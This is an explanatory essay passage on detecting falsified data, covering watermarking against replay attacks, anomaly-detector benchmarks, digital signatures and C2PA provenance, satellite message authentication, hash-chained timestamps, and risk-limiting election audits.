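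The secret signal makes the tank's temperature fluctuate about 41 percent more than it otherwise would. If the operator halves the signal, the increase is only about 12 percent, but reaching the same error rates takes about 370 readings. For larger linear systems, a theorem in Liu, Mo and Johansson's *Active Detection against Replay Attack* states that both the loss of control performance and the average rise in the alarm's measure of mismatch are proportional to the variance of the secret signal.

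Some systems can detect replayed data without the signal. Liu, Mo and Johansson explain that the replay can make the controller's estimates diverge from the recording, which triggers an ordinary alarm. In other systems the initial discrepancy fades, and the alarm then goes off no more often than it would with genuine data.

The method also assumes that the adversary can't see the secret signal. If the infected controllers at Natanz had generated the signal, the malicious code could probably have read it and calculated false readings to match. The plant would have needed to add the signal somewhere the attackers did not control.

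Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra (2022), in *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS*, tested the method on WADI, a small but real water distribution network in Singapore. They considered a thief who takes water from a pipe and hides the loss by replaying old readings. To detect the replay, they randomly varied the valves to six consumer tanks between 25 and 45 percent open. Smaller changes barely affected the measured flow.

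With batches of 10 readings, the test detected between 53 and 88 percent of replays, depending on the tank. With batches of 250, it detected all of them at five tanks and 71 percent at the sixth, where batches of 500 raised the rate only to 81 percent. Moving the valves more often uses more power and wears them out sooner, and the method doesn't suit equipment that can only be on or off. Ahmed and colleagues left for future work the case of a thief who records the readings while the secret signal is running. The tank example suggests that the detector would still catch such a recording if it compared it with the exact signal, since the old and new signals would both add to the mismatch.

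*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to camera images. In a simulation, a robot arm reached for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm, and an attacker replaced the live images with old ones. A neural network predicted how the images should change in response to the robot's commands, which included the secret signal. In 29 of 30 runs, the detector raised the alarm only after the replay began, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the other run, it also raised a false alarm beforehand. When the commands did not include the secret signal, the detector caught none of the replays.

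It also raised a false alarm in 6 of 30 runs without an attack. At that rate, if one run in 1,000 were an attack, there would be about 200 false alarms for each attack. That may be acceptable when an alarm only stops a robot for a moment. In a separate test, the robot came within 3 cm of the person's arm in 20 of 30 attacks, and in none when an alarm stopped it automatically. But the stopping system relied on the robot's own motion sensors, which the attacker could not falsify in this test.

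To reduce the drawbacks of secret signals, *DynaMark* (2025) adjusts their strength to the state of the machine and the detector's confidence. In *On Minimal Tests of Sensor Veracity for Dynamic Watermarking-Based Defense*, Satchidanandan and Kumar consider sensors that can report any false measurements, not just replay recordings.

### Detectors that learn what is normal

A plant with 100 sensors has more relationships between readings than engineers can easily write down. Researchers therefore train software on records of normal operation to flag departures from the usual patterns. A report from NIST, the US standards agency, lists earlier work modelling the normal behaviour of water systems, power grids, boilers and medical devices.

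Much of the recent work uses the same few datasets. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) tests its detector on SWaT, WADI and HAI. The SWaT data come from a small water-treatment plant next to WADI and cover 51 variables over seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. The WADI data cover 123 variables over 14 normal days and two with attacks. HAI combines real equipment with simulated power generation and includes 50 attack scenarios.

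Researchers usually summarise the results with a score called F1. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of attack readings that the detector flags. F1 combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports scores of 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI, on a scale where a perfect detector scores 1. Its method still did better on WADI than the others it was compared with. WADI contains only 15 attacks, and three of them changed the readings by less than the normal random variation, which makes them very hard for any such detector to find.

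Many higher scores come from a rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any moment of an attack, the rule counts every moment of that attack as detected. In *SRLR* (2025), two existing detectors scored 0.75 and 0.72 on attacks against a system that controls a power grid's frequency. With point adjustment, both scored 0.99.

The rule can make a useless detector look excellent. *PhaseNet++* (2026), which rejects the rule, counts 36 attacks in the SWaT data, and attacks cover about 12 percent of the test readings. At one reading a second, the average attack lasts about 25 minutes. Suppose a detector ignores the data and flags one second in 100 at random. Its ordinary F1 score would be about 0.02. If every attack lasted 25 minutes, the detector would almost certainly flag at least one second of each, and its adjusted score would be about 0.97.

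Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high for a control room. *PhaseNet++* sets its alarm at a level that about 1 percent of normal samples exceed. A plant that checked one sample a minute would get about 14 false alarms a day, and its operators may start to ignore them.

The datasets also have faults. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) reports that a few WADI channels contain physically impossible values after standard scaling, and that someone apparently recalibrated one channel between the normal recording and the attack recording. A detector that flags the recalibration could be scored as having detected an attack. Checking published results is harder because the SWaT and WADI licences don't allow researchers to redistribute the data, as *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) notes.

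A more basic limitation is that the recorded attacks were not meant to evade the detectors that researchers now test on them. Islam and colleagues simulated an attacker on the power grid who did try to evade such detectors and usually succeeded. High scores on old attacks are therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch an adversary who can study it and adapt.

### Whether more sensors make deception harder

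Phones, doorbell cameras and other networked sensors are recording more and more of what happens. *The Erosion of Secrecy Under AI-Enhanced Surveillance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this will make sustained deception harder, even though AI makes individual fakes easy to produce. Real events leave traces in many places, and those traces are consistent with each other. A liar would have to fake matching traces for every sensor that could have recorded the event, and keep them consistent for as long as anyone stores the data. The essay also predicts that AI will make it easier to check for inconsistencies.

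The argument holds only if checking evidence continues to take far fewer resources than inventing consistent evidence. That seems likely for a false claim that a large factory burned down, because thousands of people and devices would contradict it. It is less likely for a claim about what one machine did inside a locked building, where a single company may own every sensor. The essay accepts that some areas will have too few sensors, and gives little direct evidence on how the resources required will compare elsewhere.

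It also relies on the sensors and data centres remaining under separate control. The essay concedes that if a few organisations controlled enough of them, they could manipulate information almost at will. They would still suffer some harm, because decisions based on false information eventually go wrong, but someone who wants to hide one event may need the falsehood to last only a week.

More sensors can make deception harder for one adversary and easier for another. If 1,000 doorbell cameras store their recordings with one company, a burglar would have to deal with many cameras, while an insider with enough access to the company's storage could alter all the recordings at once. Central storage in Beijing helped expose the fraud in Xi'an, but it would also have let anyone who controlled the database change the readings of every station in the country's network. If other organisations had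 kept their own copies from the start, that person would have had to alter those copies too.

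## Signed data, timestamps and provenance

An organisation can detect later changes to a database by keeping a hash of it instead of a copy. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. Combining a hash with a secret key gives a digital signature, and publishing the hash gives a timestamp. Both help to record a piece of data's provenance, meaning where it came from and what people did to it.

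### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into a number with 256 binary digits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so changing one letter gives an unrelated result. Two different files could have the same hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair. Trying files at random would take about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts.

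Scientific American's *The new forensic science of proving what's real* describes an imaginary murder case in which prosecutors print the hash of a fake video in a sworn statement. An examiner for the defence computes the hash of the file on her USB drive and gets the same result, which shows only that both sides have the same file.

A hash doesn't show who produced a file, and someone who replaces the file can usually replace the hash beside it. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. In the RSA method, the public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d. If h is the hash of the file, the signature is

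s = hᵈ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone can then check that sᵉ mod n equals h.

Suppose n = 33, e = 3, d = 7 and the hash is 5. The signature is the remainder when 5⁷ = 78,125 is divided by 33, which is 14. The checker calculates 14³ = 2,744 and divides it by 33, which leaves a remainder of 5 and matches the hash. If someone edits the file and its hash becomes 6, the check fails. A forger could work out d by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real values of n have more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor numbers that large with an ordinary computer.

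### A signed photograph from camera to viewer

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), founded in 2021, publishes the main standard for signing pictures and recordings. *Solutions to Deepfakes* (Vilesov, Tian and colleagues, 2024) explains how it can apply to a photograph. Before the camera takes any pictures, its manufacturer creates a pair of keys and registers the public key with a certificate authority. The authority checks who the manufacturer is and issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to that company.

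When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera computes a hash of the image, signs it, and stores the signature and certificate in the file. The certificate is the same type that websites use. The viewer's software computes the hash again and checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted authorities. C2PA (2025) dates its official trust list to January 2024.

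Cropping the picture changes its hash, so the camera's signature no longer matches. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, editing software that follows the standard adds a signed entry describing the change and preserves the earlier history. The viewer then depends on the editing software as well as the camera.

If a file's signature is valid, and nobody has stolen the key or broken the signature scheme, the viewer knows which key signed the file and that nobody has changed the signed data since. The signature doesn't show that the scene was real, that the sensor measured it correctly or that the caption is true. Kevin Fu and Wenyuan Xu, who study attacks on sensors, wrote in 2018 that a secure processor will sign false sensor data.

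Someone can produce false camera data simply by photographing a screen. Vilesov and colleagues generated a fake picture, displayed it and photographed it with ProofMode, a phone app that follows the C2PA standard, and the photo passed the check. The forger in Scientific American's story also films a screen, which damages the AI generator's watermark and gives the video a valid signature from the phone. The examiner can tell from a faint flicker that somebody filmed a screen, but an honest person might have done that to save security footage before the system overwrote it.

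Vilesov and colleagues suggest that cameras could also measure depth or the polarisation of light, which are harder to imitate on a screen. They concede that a forger could build something like a virtual-reality headset for a two-lens camera. They propose that the file record whether the scene was flat and that viewers judge what that means, since honest people also photograph paintings and documents.

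### Nikon's revoked certificates

In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera. Within weeks, photographer Adam Horshack showed that the multiple-exposure mode could make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended the signing service in September and revoked all the certificates it had issued. Revoking a certificate means announcing that software should no longer accept it, which works only if the viewer's software checks for such announcements.

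The signatures correctly showed that a Nikon camera had signed the files and that nobody had changed them since. Nobody had stolen a key or broken the cryptography. The mistake was inferring that the camera had taken the pictures.

Revoking the certificates also takes away evidence for genuine photographs signed with them. If a thief steals a key in June, viewers can still trust a picture that was demonstrably signed in May. But the Nikon flaw existed from the first day of the service, so there is no cutoff date before which signatures can be trusted.

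In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated image that passed verification as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera phone app, which had C2PA's highest security rating.

Adoption is still patchy because the standard is voluntary and many websites discard the data. Scientific American reports that in 2025 Washington Post journalists attached credentials to an AI-generated video, and every major platform they uploaded it to removed the credentials. A missing credential is therefore weak evidence that a picture is fake.

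In September 2026 Apple introduced a separate system, Reference Image, for the iPhone 18 Pro. The phone signs the data at the camera sensor, and Apple's servers turn it into a viewable picture with Apple's signature, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). The photographer has to choose this mode. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) reports restrictions at launch in China and the European Union.

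Apple (2026) argues that systems based on C2PA attach provenance only after capture, and that a failure at any later stage of editing can mislead viewers without their being able to notice. This criticism is fair for long editing histories, though the Nikon signed pictures before they left the camera. Apple's design requires viewers to trust fewer parties but makes them depend heavily on one company. Software developers quoted by InfoQ objected that users could still photograph a screen.

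### People who can't or won't sign

The human rights organisation WITNESS helped create ProofMode's predecessor in 2013, but its *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), which draws on 21 interviews, warned that signing technology could exclude the people who most need to be believed. Someone with an old phone or a poor internet connection might be unable to produce a verified picture. An app might also reject a phone with a modified operating system, because it could no longer rely on the phone's location data or software.

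Signing can also expose the photographer. Many of these apps record the time and place, and a person who films police violence in an authoritarian country may not want that information on a company's server. Apple similarly criticizes C2PA because it can tie a picture to a particular device or person. Apple promises anonymity in its own system, but InfoQ notes that this promise depends on Apple's servers.

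WITNESS wanted signing to be optional, with no penalty for refusing. That will be difficult if signing becomes common. Suppose fakes are never signed, and a viewer thinks a picture has an 80 percent chance of being genuine before checking for a signature. If only 1 percent of genuine pictures are signed, a missing signature hardly changes that estimate. If 90 percent are signed, a missing signature multiplies the odds by 0.1, and the probability falls to 29 percent. A viewer who knows that the photographer's phone couldn't sign pictures should ignore the missing signature, but most viewers won't know that.

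Control of the keys matters as much as access to the technology. The maintainer of the trust list decides whose cameras are trusted, and anyone who holds a private key can sign a forgery. If a police force controls the keys for its own body cameras, a valid signature on doctored footage shows only that the force approved it. WITNESS also worried that people would take a tick beside a picture as an endorsement of the caption.

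### Authenticated satellite messages

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) lets a receiver check that Galileo produced the data in a navigation message, such as the satellite's orbit and clock corrections. The European Union declared it operational in July 2025, after several years of public testing. Receivers need suitable software to use it, and ships that use only the old civilian GPS signal get no benefit.

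Galileo satellites can send only about 20 bits of authentication data per second, so an ordinary 512-bit signature takes about 26 seconds to send. Their authentication protocol, OSNMA, therefore uses signatures rarely and protects most messages with short tags. The satellite computes each tag from the message and a secret key, then broadcasts the key about 30 seconds later. The receiver stores the message and tag until the key arrives, then uses the key to check that they match.

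A forger could also broadcast a false key, so the keys form a chain in which each one is the hash of the next:

kᵢ = H(kᵢ₊₁)

The operators start from a secret last key, hash it repeatedly, and release the results in reverse order. A receiver that already trusts kᵢ can hash a new key and check whether the result is kᵢ. A forger would have to reverse the hash function to predict the next key. An ordinary digital signature confirms the key at the start of the chain.

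Once the satellites release a key, anyone can use it to compute valid tags for false messages. The receiver therefore needs a clock accurate enough to tell whether a message arrived before its key became public.

OSNMA protects the content of a message but not its arrival time, and the receiver calculates its position from arrival times. If a spoofer picks up the genuine signals at a harbour and immediately rebroadcasts them to a ship 3 km away, the trip delays them all equally, by at least 10 microseconds. This delay changes only the receiver's estimate of its clock error, so the ship appears to be in the harbour and all the messages pass the authentication check.

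A receiver that had been keeping accurate time might detect the sudden 10-microsecond change in its clock error, but one the crew had just switched on would have no earlier error to compare it with. A spoofer with better equipment could also delay each satellite's signal separately to produce other false positions, still without altering a message.

### Timestamps that nobody can quietly rewrite

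A signature contains no reliable date, because the signer can set the computer's clock to any time. One solution is to send the file's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. But the service could collude with the signer to backdate the document.

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta published a solution in 1991, while working at the research company Bellcore. Each new timestamp includes a hash of the one before it. In a simplified form,

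Lₙ = H(Lₙ₋₁, xₙ, tₙ)

where xₙ is the hash of document number n, tₙ is its time, and Lₙ is the new link in the chain. Changing document 50 changes link 50, which changes link 51 and every later one. The service can't insert a document between two others without contradicting the timestamps that later customers already hold.

If the service controlled every copy of the chain, it could recalculate all the links. The service can prevent this by publishing a recent link somewhere it can't alter. In 1995 Surety, a company that Haber and Stornetta founded, began printing a hash every week in the classified advertisements of the New York Times. To rewrite an old record without detection, someone would have to replace that week's newspaper in libraries and private collections. One printed hash can cover a million documents. If the service combines their hashes in pairs, then combines the results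 in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, the owner of one document needs only about 20 other hashes to connect it to the printed one.

Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, use the same kind of link. Many computers hold copies of the ledger, and these copies serve the same purpose as the newspaper. *I Wasn't There* (Shapiro, Alpturer and colleagues, 2024) explains that publishing a hash can prove that a document existed by a certain date without revealing its contents. However, a hash can reveal a short record, despite the paper's claim that a hash alone reveals nothing about the message. A temperature between −30.0°C and 50.0°C, given to a tenth of a degree, has only 801 possible values, so anyone can hash them all to find the match. Adding a long secret random number to the record before hashing it prevents this.

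A published hash shows that a file existed by the publication date, but not how much earlier it was made. Shapiro and colleagues use the example of someone who publishes the hash of a photograph as an alibi for that day, though the photograph could be a week old. A signer can show that a signature is recent by including a random number that a newspaper or laboratory published that morning. The picture may still be old, unless the camera signs only what it has just captured.

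Someone can also cheat by timestamping several versions of a record and later producing only the one that suits them. The factory owner in the earlier flood insurance example could create two versions of the night's water levels, one with a flood and one without, and timestamp both. If the real river stays low, the owner can still produce the flood version with a genuine timestamp. The insurer can prevent this by requiring the gauge to submit exactly one numbered hash an hour to a named service, which also makes a missing hour obvious. But a hash can't restore missing data. If somebody had timestamped the surveillance footage that officials deleted in Xi'an, investigators would have known that it was gone but not what it contained.

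A timestamp does not help if the first entry is false. Suppose the French weather service had linked every reading from Charles de Gaulle airport in a hash chain and printed the day's last hash in Le Monde. Its records for 15 April 2026 would still show 21.9°C, and the printed hash would be very strong evidence that nobody had changed the figure since that evening. The timestamp would help only to refute a later claim that the thermometer had shown something else.

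### A seismic station that both sides distrust

During the Cold War, American engineers planned unattended seismic stations inside the Soviet Union to detect underground nuclear tests. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, worked on how to make the stations' data trustworthy. Both countries needed to be sure of the transmissions, the inspecting country that the host had not changed the readings and the host that the station wasn't also sending out secrets.

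Encrypting the data would satisfy the inspectors, since the host could not produce a convincing false message without the key. But the host couldn't read what the station was transmitting. Sending readable data without protection would solve that problem but let the host change the readings.

A digital signature mostly satisfies both. The station sends readable measurements and signs them with a private key sealed inside it. The host can read every message and check it with the public key before letting it out, but can't forge one.

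If the inspectors built the station and kept a copy of the private key, they could still forge a recording of a nuclear test and accuse the host. Simmons's answer was to give each side its own signing device in the station and accept only data that both devices had signed. Neither country could then forge a record alone or plausibly claim that the other had invented a genuine one. Other governments could check both signatures with the public keys.

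Simmons also discovered that a signature can hide a message. In the late 1970s, American officials were considering a plan that would let Soviet sensors count missiles spread among 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. Many signature methods can produce a large number of valid signatures for the same data. A dishonest device could generate about 1,000 of them and send the one whose last ten bits encoded a chosen silo number. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 silos, and every signature would pass the ordinary check. The host therefore has to read the data and also restrict how the device generates signatures.

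Stations that monitor compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty now sign their data. Despite the signatures, a country could try to hide a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which weakens the vibrations before they reach the seismometer. To detect such a test, inspectors need other evidence, such as radioactive gas or measurements from other stations.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

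On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency urged operators of US national security systems to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, and referred to recent discoveries by AI companies. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards issued by NIST.

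Outside experts have tried to work out which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. These curves, of which P-256 and Ed25519 are the best known, allow shorter keys and signatures than RSA. The NSA told operators to look for them but not for RSA, and it still accepts P-384, a larger curve, as a temporary measure. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced, because earlier NSA guidance already preferred P-384 and RSA with long keys.

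*What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) adds evidence that favours Valsorda. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 in certificates that can authorise other certificates, but will still accept 2,048-bit RSA there, even though P-256 is stronger by the usual estimates. The NSA's old preferences don't explain this decision.

RSA may not be safe either. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). However, SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring large numbers.

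If Valsorda is right, someone may eventually be able to calculate a private key from the public one and sign a forgery with it. This matters for C2PA. docs.rs' *c2pa 0.82.1*, the documentation for a software kit that implements the standard, lists seven signing methods, including P-256 and Ed25519, and none is post-quantum. OSNMA's specification also allows P-256 for the signature that confirms the start of its key chain, but offers a larger curve as an alternative.

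The announcement doesn't show that anyone has forged a signature, and nobody outside the companies and governments involved seems to know how much a forgery would cost. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a computer's security chip costs tens of thousands of dollars at most, so even a weakened key may be no easier to break than the chip that holds it. Somebody who wants one fake photograph can photograph a screen for almost nothing. The keys of certificate authorities are much more valuable targets, because a forger who had one could issue certificates for cameras that don't exist.

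Replacing the algorithms will be slow for some hardware. Garrett notes that in one common type of security chip, most chips more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. The replacement algorithms are also newer and less tested. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that earlier in 2026, researchers used Anthropic's Claude to weaken HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature method that no production system was using.

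Old signatures can keep much of their value if there is independent evidence of their date. If a newspaper printed a hash covering a signed photograph in 2024, someone who learned to forge that signature in 2026 can't have made it. This depends on the hash function being secure, and the part of the NSA's advice that Valsorda and Garrett quote lists no hash functions among the algorithms to look for. The printed hash doesn't rule out a forger who found the signature's weaknesses before 2024 and kept quiet, because those weaknesses have always been in the mathematics. For files without such a timestamp, an archive can hash the signed originals now and publish the result, without waiting to learn which algorithms are weak.

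## Paper records and audits by sampling

Many election officials keep a paper ballot from every voter and compare a random sample of the ballots with the computer's records. This can reveal that the computer recorded votes wrongly, which a published hash cannot do. It is probably the most fully developed method for checking a digital record that somebody may have falsified.

### Software independence

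Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, call a voting system software-independent if an undetected software fault can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome. The software may still be faulty or malicious, but there must be a way to detect a wrong outcome without relying on the software.

A recount can't detect votes that a touchscreen machine recorded wrongly if the machine keeps them only in its memory. If its software records one in every 50 votes for Smith as a vote for Jones, counting the stored votes again gives the same false total. Printing them doesn't help, because the printer gets them from the same software, so the paper will match the memory however many votes are wrong.

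A paper ballot passes the test if the voter marks it by hand, or if a machine prints it and the voter reads it before it goes into the box. Software can't change the ink afterwards, so a hand count would find Smith's missing votes. If the paper is legally the official ballot, officials can also use it to correct the outcome. Otherwise they may have to hold the election again. Rivest and Wack call a system strongly software-independent if it allows the outcome to be corrected without a new election.

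Testing the machines is a weaker safeguard, because malicious software could behave properly during a test, as Volkswagen's did. Tests can also miss ordinary faults. Rivest and Wack mention a voting system that held only 3,000 votes when officials expected it to hold 10,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to re-run part of the election. Rivest and Wack also advise against using a second computer from another manufacturer as the check, since both records would then depend on software.

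### How a risk-limiting audit works

Paper records protect an election only if someone checks them. India's election commission decided to count the paper slips from 5 percent of polling booths in each district. In *Auditing Indian Elections*, Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues (2019) consider this check too weak. Suppose someone changes a close result in a district of 200 booths by falsifying the totals from five of them. Checking 5 percent of the booths at random, which is ten, would miss all five 77 percent of the time.

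In 2008 the statistician Philip Stark introduced a method now known as the risk-limiting audit. Auditors examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they don't find that evidence, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) explains the procedure.

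Officials first secure the paper and write a manifest, which lists every batch of ballots and the number in each. Before drawing the sample, they must also commit to the computer's record of each ballot by publishing the records or a hash of them, and check that the records add up to the announced totals. Otherwise, someone who had falsified the records could correct the entries for the ballots the auditors were about to examine and leave the rest unchanged.

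The draw usually starts with dice. In November 2026, randomly picked state employees in Georgia rolled 20 ten-sided dice, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). The roll gives one of 10²⁰ possible numbers, and a published program uses that number and a hash function to calculate a list of ballots. The list can't be known before the roll, but anyone can repeat the calculation afterwards. If the batches contain 230, 312 and 280 ballots and the program picks number 254, the auditors take the 24th ballot from the second batch. They read the vote on it and compare it with the computer's record.

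The risk limit is the largest chance that an audit fails to correct a wrong outcome, where "wrong" means that a full hand count of the paper would show a different winner. With a risk limit of 5 percent, a wrong outcome has at least a 95 percent chance of leading to a full hand count, even if an adversary who knew the audit rules caused the error. Lindeman and Stark warn that people sometimes mistake the risk limit for the chance that the final result is wrong. If one reported outcome in 100 were wrong, audits with a 5 percent limit would leave at most one in 2,000 wrong.

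### Why about 311 ballots can be enough

Suppose 100,000 people vote, and the computer reports 51,000 votes for Jones and 49,000 for Smith, a margin of 2,000. One false record can add at most two votes to the margin, by turning a Smith vote into a Jones vote. So if Jones didn't win, at least 1,000 records, or 1 percent, must be false. The chance that n randomly drawn ballots all match their records is then at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent when n reaches 299.

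The usual formula requires slightly more. If the auditors find no discrepancies, the version in Mohanty and colleagues becomes

n ≥ 2γ ln(1/α) / μ

Here α is the risk limit and μ is the margin in votes divided by the number of all ballots, including blank and invalid ones. The factor γ, usually 1.03905, makes the audit less sensitive to a single serious error. For this election,

2 × 1.03905 × ln(1/0.05) / 0.02 ≈ 311.3

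so the auditors need 312 whole ballots. The formula is a cautious approximation, and the exact rule in the course notes *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* gives 310.

If γ were exactly 1, finding one Smith vote that the computer had recorded for Jones would force a full hand count. With the usual γ, such an error adds about 341 ballots to the sample. A smaller error, such as a Smith vote recorded as blank, adds about 68.

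The formula assumes that every ballot has the same chance of being selected in each draw, even if it has already been drawn. The auditors also have to choose α and γ before they start. Most importantly, the paper records have to be accurate.

The size of the electorate affects the sample size only through μ. In a state with 10 million voters and the same 2 percent margin, at least 100,000 records, still 1 percent of the total, would have to be false to change the winner, so 312 ballots are again enough. A margin of 0.2 percent would require 3,113 ballots in either place.

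Some voting systems can't export a record of each ballot. For those systems, auditors can tally the votes on randomly drawn ballots, as in an opinion poll, but this takes far more ballots when the result is close. The table uses Lindeman and Stark's figures for a 10 percent risk limit, and assumes two candidates and no invalid votes.

| Winner's share | Margin | Ballots needed on average without individual records | Ballots needed with individual records, if all match |
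|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 120 | 24 |
| 55% | 10% | 480 | 48 |
| 52% | 4% | 3,860 | 120 |

Lindeman and Stark calculate that, even without individual records, checking about 97 ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California, where 13.7 million people voted and he got 61 percent of the vote.

### Audits in practice

In 2011, auditors in Merced, California, checked a mayoral election in which voters had cast 7,120 ballots. The county's system couldn't report how it had read each ballot, so a doctoral student wrote software to read scanned images of them all. His count gave the same winner as the official one, with a margin of 192 votes. He put his readings online before the auditors drew 198 ballots to check. Every ballot matched his software's reading, which confirmed the winner at a 10 percent risk limit.

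Georgia's audit of the November 2026 elections was much larger. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that it covered 20 contests with a 5 percent risk limit. Counties hand counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots. Roughly 300 of the 1.5 million votes they checked, or about 0.02 percent, differed from the reported results, which officials considered normal for a hand count. The result is strong statistical evidence that the reported winners won, provided the paper was genuine. Georgia's secretary of state overstated it by calling it "hard, mathematical proof" that votes were secure.

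Georgia had to count so many ballots because it checks whole batches. Lindeman and Stark write that 100 random ballots can be almost as informative as all the ballots from 100 random precincts. Stark (2023) calculated that Georgia's 2022 audit, which covered more than 231,000 ballot cards, would have needed only about 1,300 with his newer method.

Colorado's secretary of state said the November 2026 audit had found no discrepancies, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026). Hand-marked ballots usually include a few unclear marks that people and scanners read differently, so the statement may mean only that no discrepancy threatened an outcome.

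Texas began its first mandatory risk-limiting audit the same month. It included a US Senate race that Democrat James Talarico had won by 12 points, or about 1.19 million votes. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) quotes Joe Oltmann, a conservative podcaster, who said that "a dice roll is not an audit" and demanded a full hand count. But with a margin that wide, comparing 52 random ballots with their records would meet a 5 percent risk limit if all of them matched. The dice also prevent officials from choosing ballots they know to be correct.

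The critics had a better case on other points. Oltmann also wanted officials to publish their records of who had held the ballots, and the audit does depend on those records. Lara Logan, a former television correspondent, wanted an investigation into whether the voters were eligible, which comparing ballots with computer records can't establish.

### How the paper can mislead

If someone replaces paper ballots to match false computer records, the audit will confirm the false result. Lindeman and Stark therefore want officials to check before the audit that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots. Without convincing evidence of this, they write, the audit "might be mere theater". Fryklund's guide for election observers, *Risk-Limiting Audits*, also requires a complete chain of custody, meaning a record of everyone who has held the ballots.

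If the paper is genuine, an audit with a 5 percent risk limit is at least 20 times more likely to confirm the reported winner if they won than if they lost. Drawing more ballots raises that ratio, but only up to the usual limit of 1/m. Here m is the probability that, if the reported winner lost, someone has falsified the paper to hide it.

Falsifying the paper ballots is hard in a large election. To hide a false 2 percent margin among 10 million ballots, an adversary would have to replace at least 100,000 of them, probably in hundreds of storage rooms. In a town with 10,000 ballots, replacing 100 in one room could be enough. The audit sample is the same size in both places, but the town may need better locks to protect its ballots.

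An adversary could also leave the computer records alone and alter only the paper. The audit would find discrepancies and lead to a full hand count, which would replace a correct result with a false one. Lindeman and Stark's claim that these audits can't harm a correct outcome holds only if the paper is intact.

Another weakness of machine-printed ballots is that voters may not read them. In a mock election run by University of Michigan researchers, the machines changed one vote on every printout. Among voters who got no reminder to check, fewer than 7 percent told a poll worker that something was wrong. If machines altered 1 percent of the printouts in an election with a million voters, the margin could change by 2 points. The same reporting rate would produce fewer than 700 complaints, or about one per polling place if they were spread across 700 polling places.

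Each of those voters could get a new ballot but couldn't prove that the machine, rather than the voter, had made the mistake. Appel and Stark (2020) discuss this problem as a matter of contestability, which they treat separately from software independence. Blind voters may be unable to check a printed ballot without more software to read it aloud.

An audit would not find the altered votes, because the printouts and the computer would agree. Georgia also audited digital images of its ballots after a runoff in June 2026. That audit would have counted a wrong name as a match if a machine had printed it clearly, so the result reported in The Citizen's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) doesn't show that the machines recorded voters' choices more accurately than hand-marked ballots did. The images are also computer files, so checking them without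 the paper is not software-independent.

Auditors also need to know how many people voted. If someone puts 3,000 extra ballots in the boxes and adds 3,000 matching computer records, the two will match in every comparison. A signed list of voters at each polling place would reveal the excess, unless that person can alter the list too. Mohanty and colleagues report a concern that Indian voting machines could add votes and print matching slips while the voter isn't looking, because nobody can see how many slips fall into the box.

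If auditors can't find a ballot selected for the audit, they can count it as a vote for the loser, so that missing ballots never make the reported winner look safer. But they can't do this for too many ballots. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) calculates that, with the usual settings, a comparison audit can finish without a full count only if the possible surplus of ballots over computer records is less than a fifth of the margin. With 100,000 records and a 2 percent margin, the possible surplus must be less than 400 ballots.

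### Other records with a physical original

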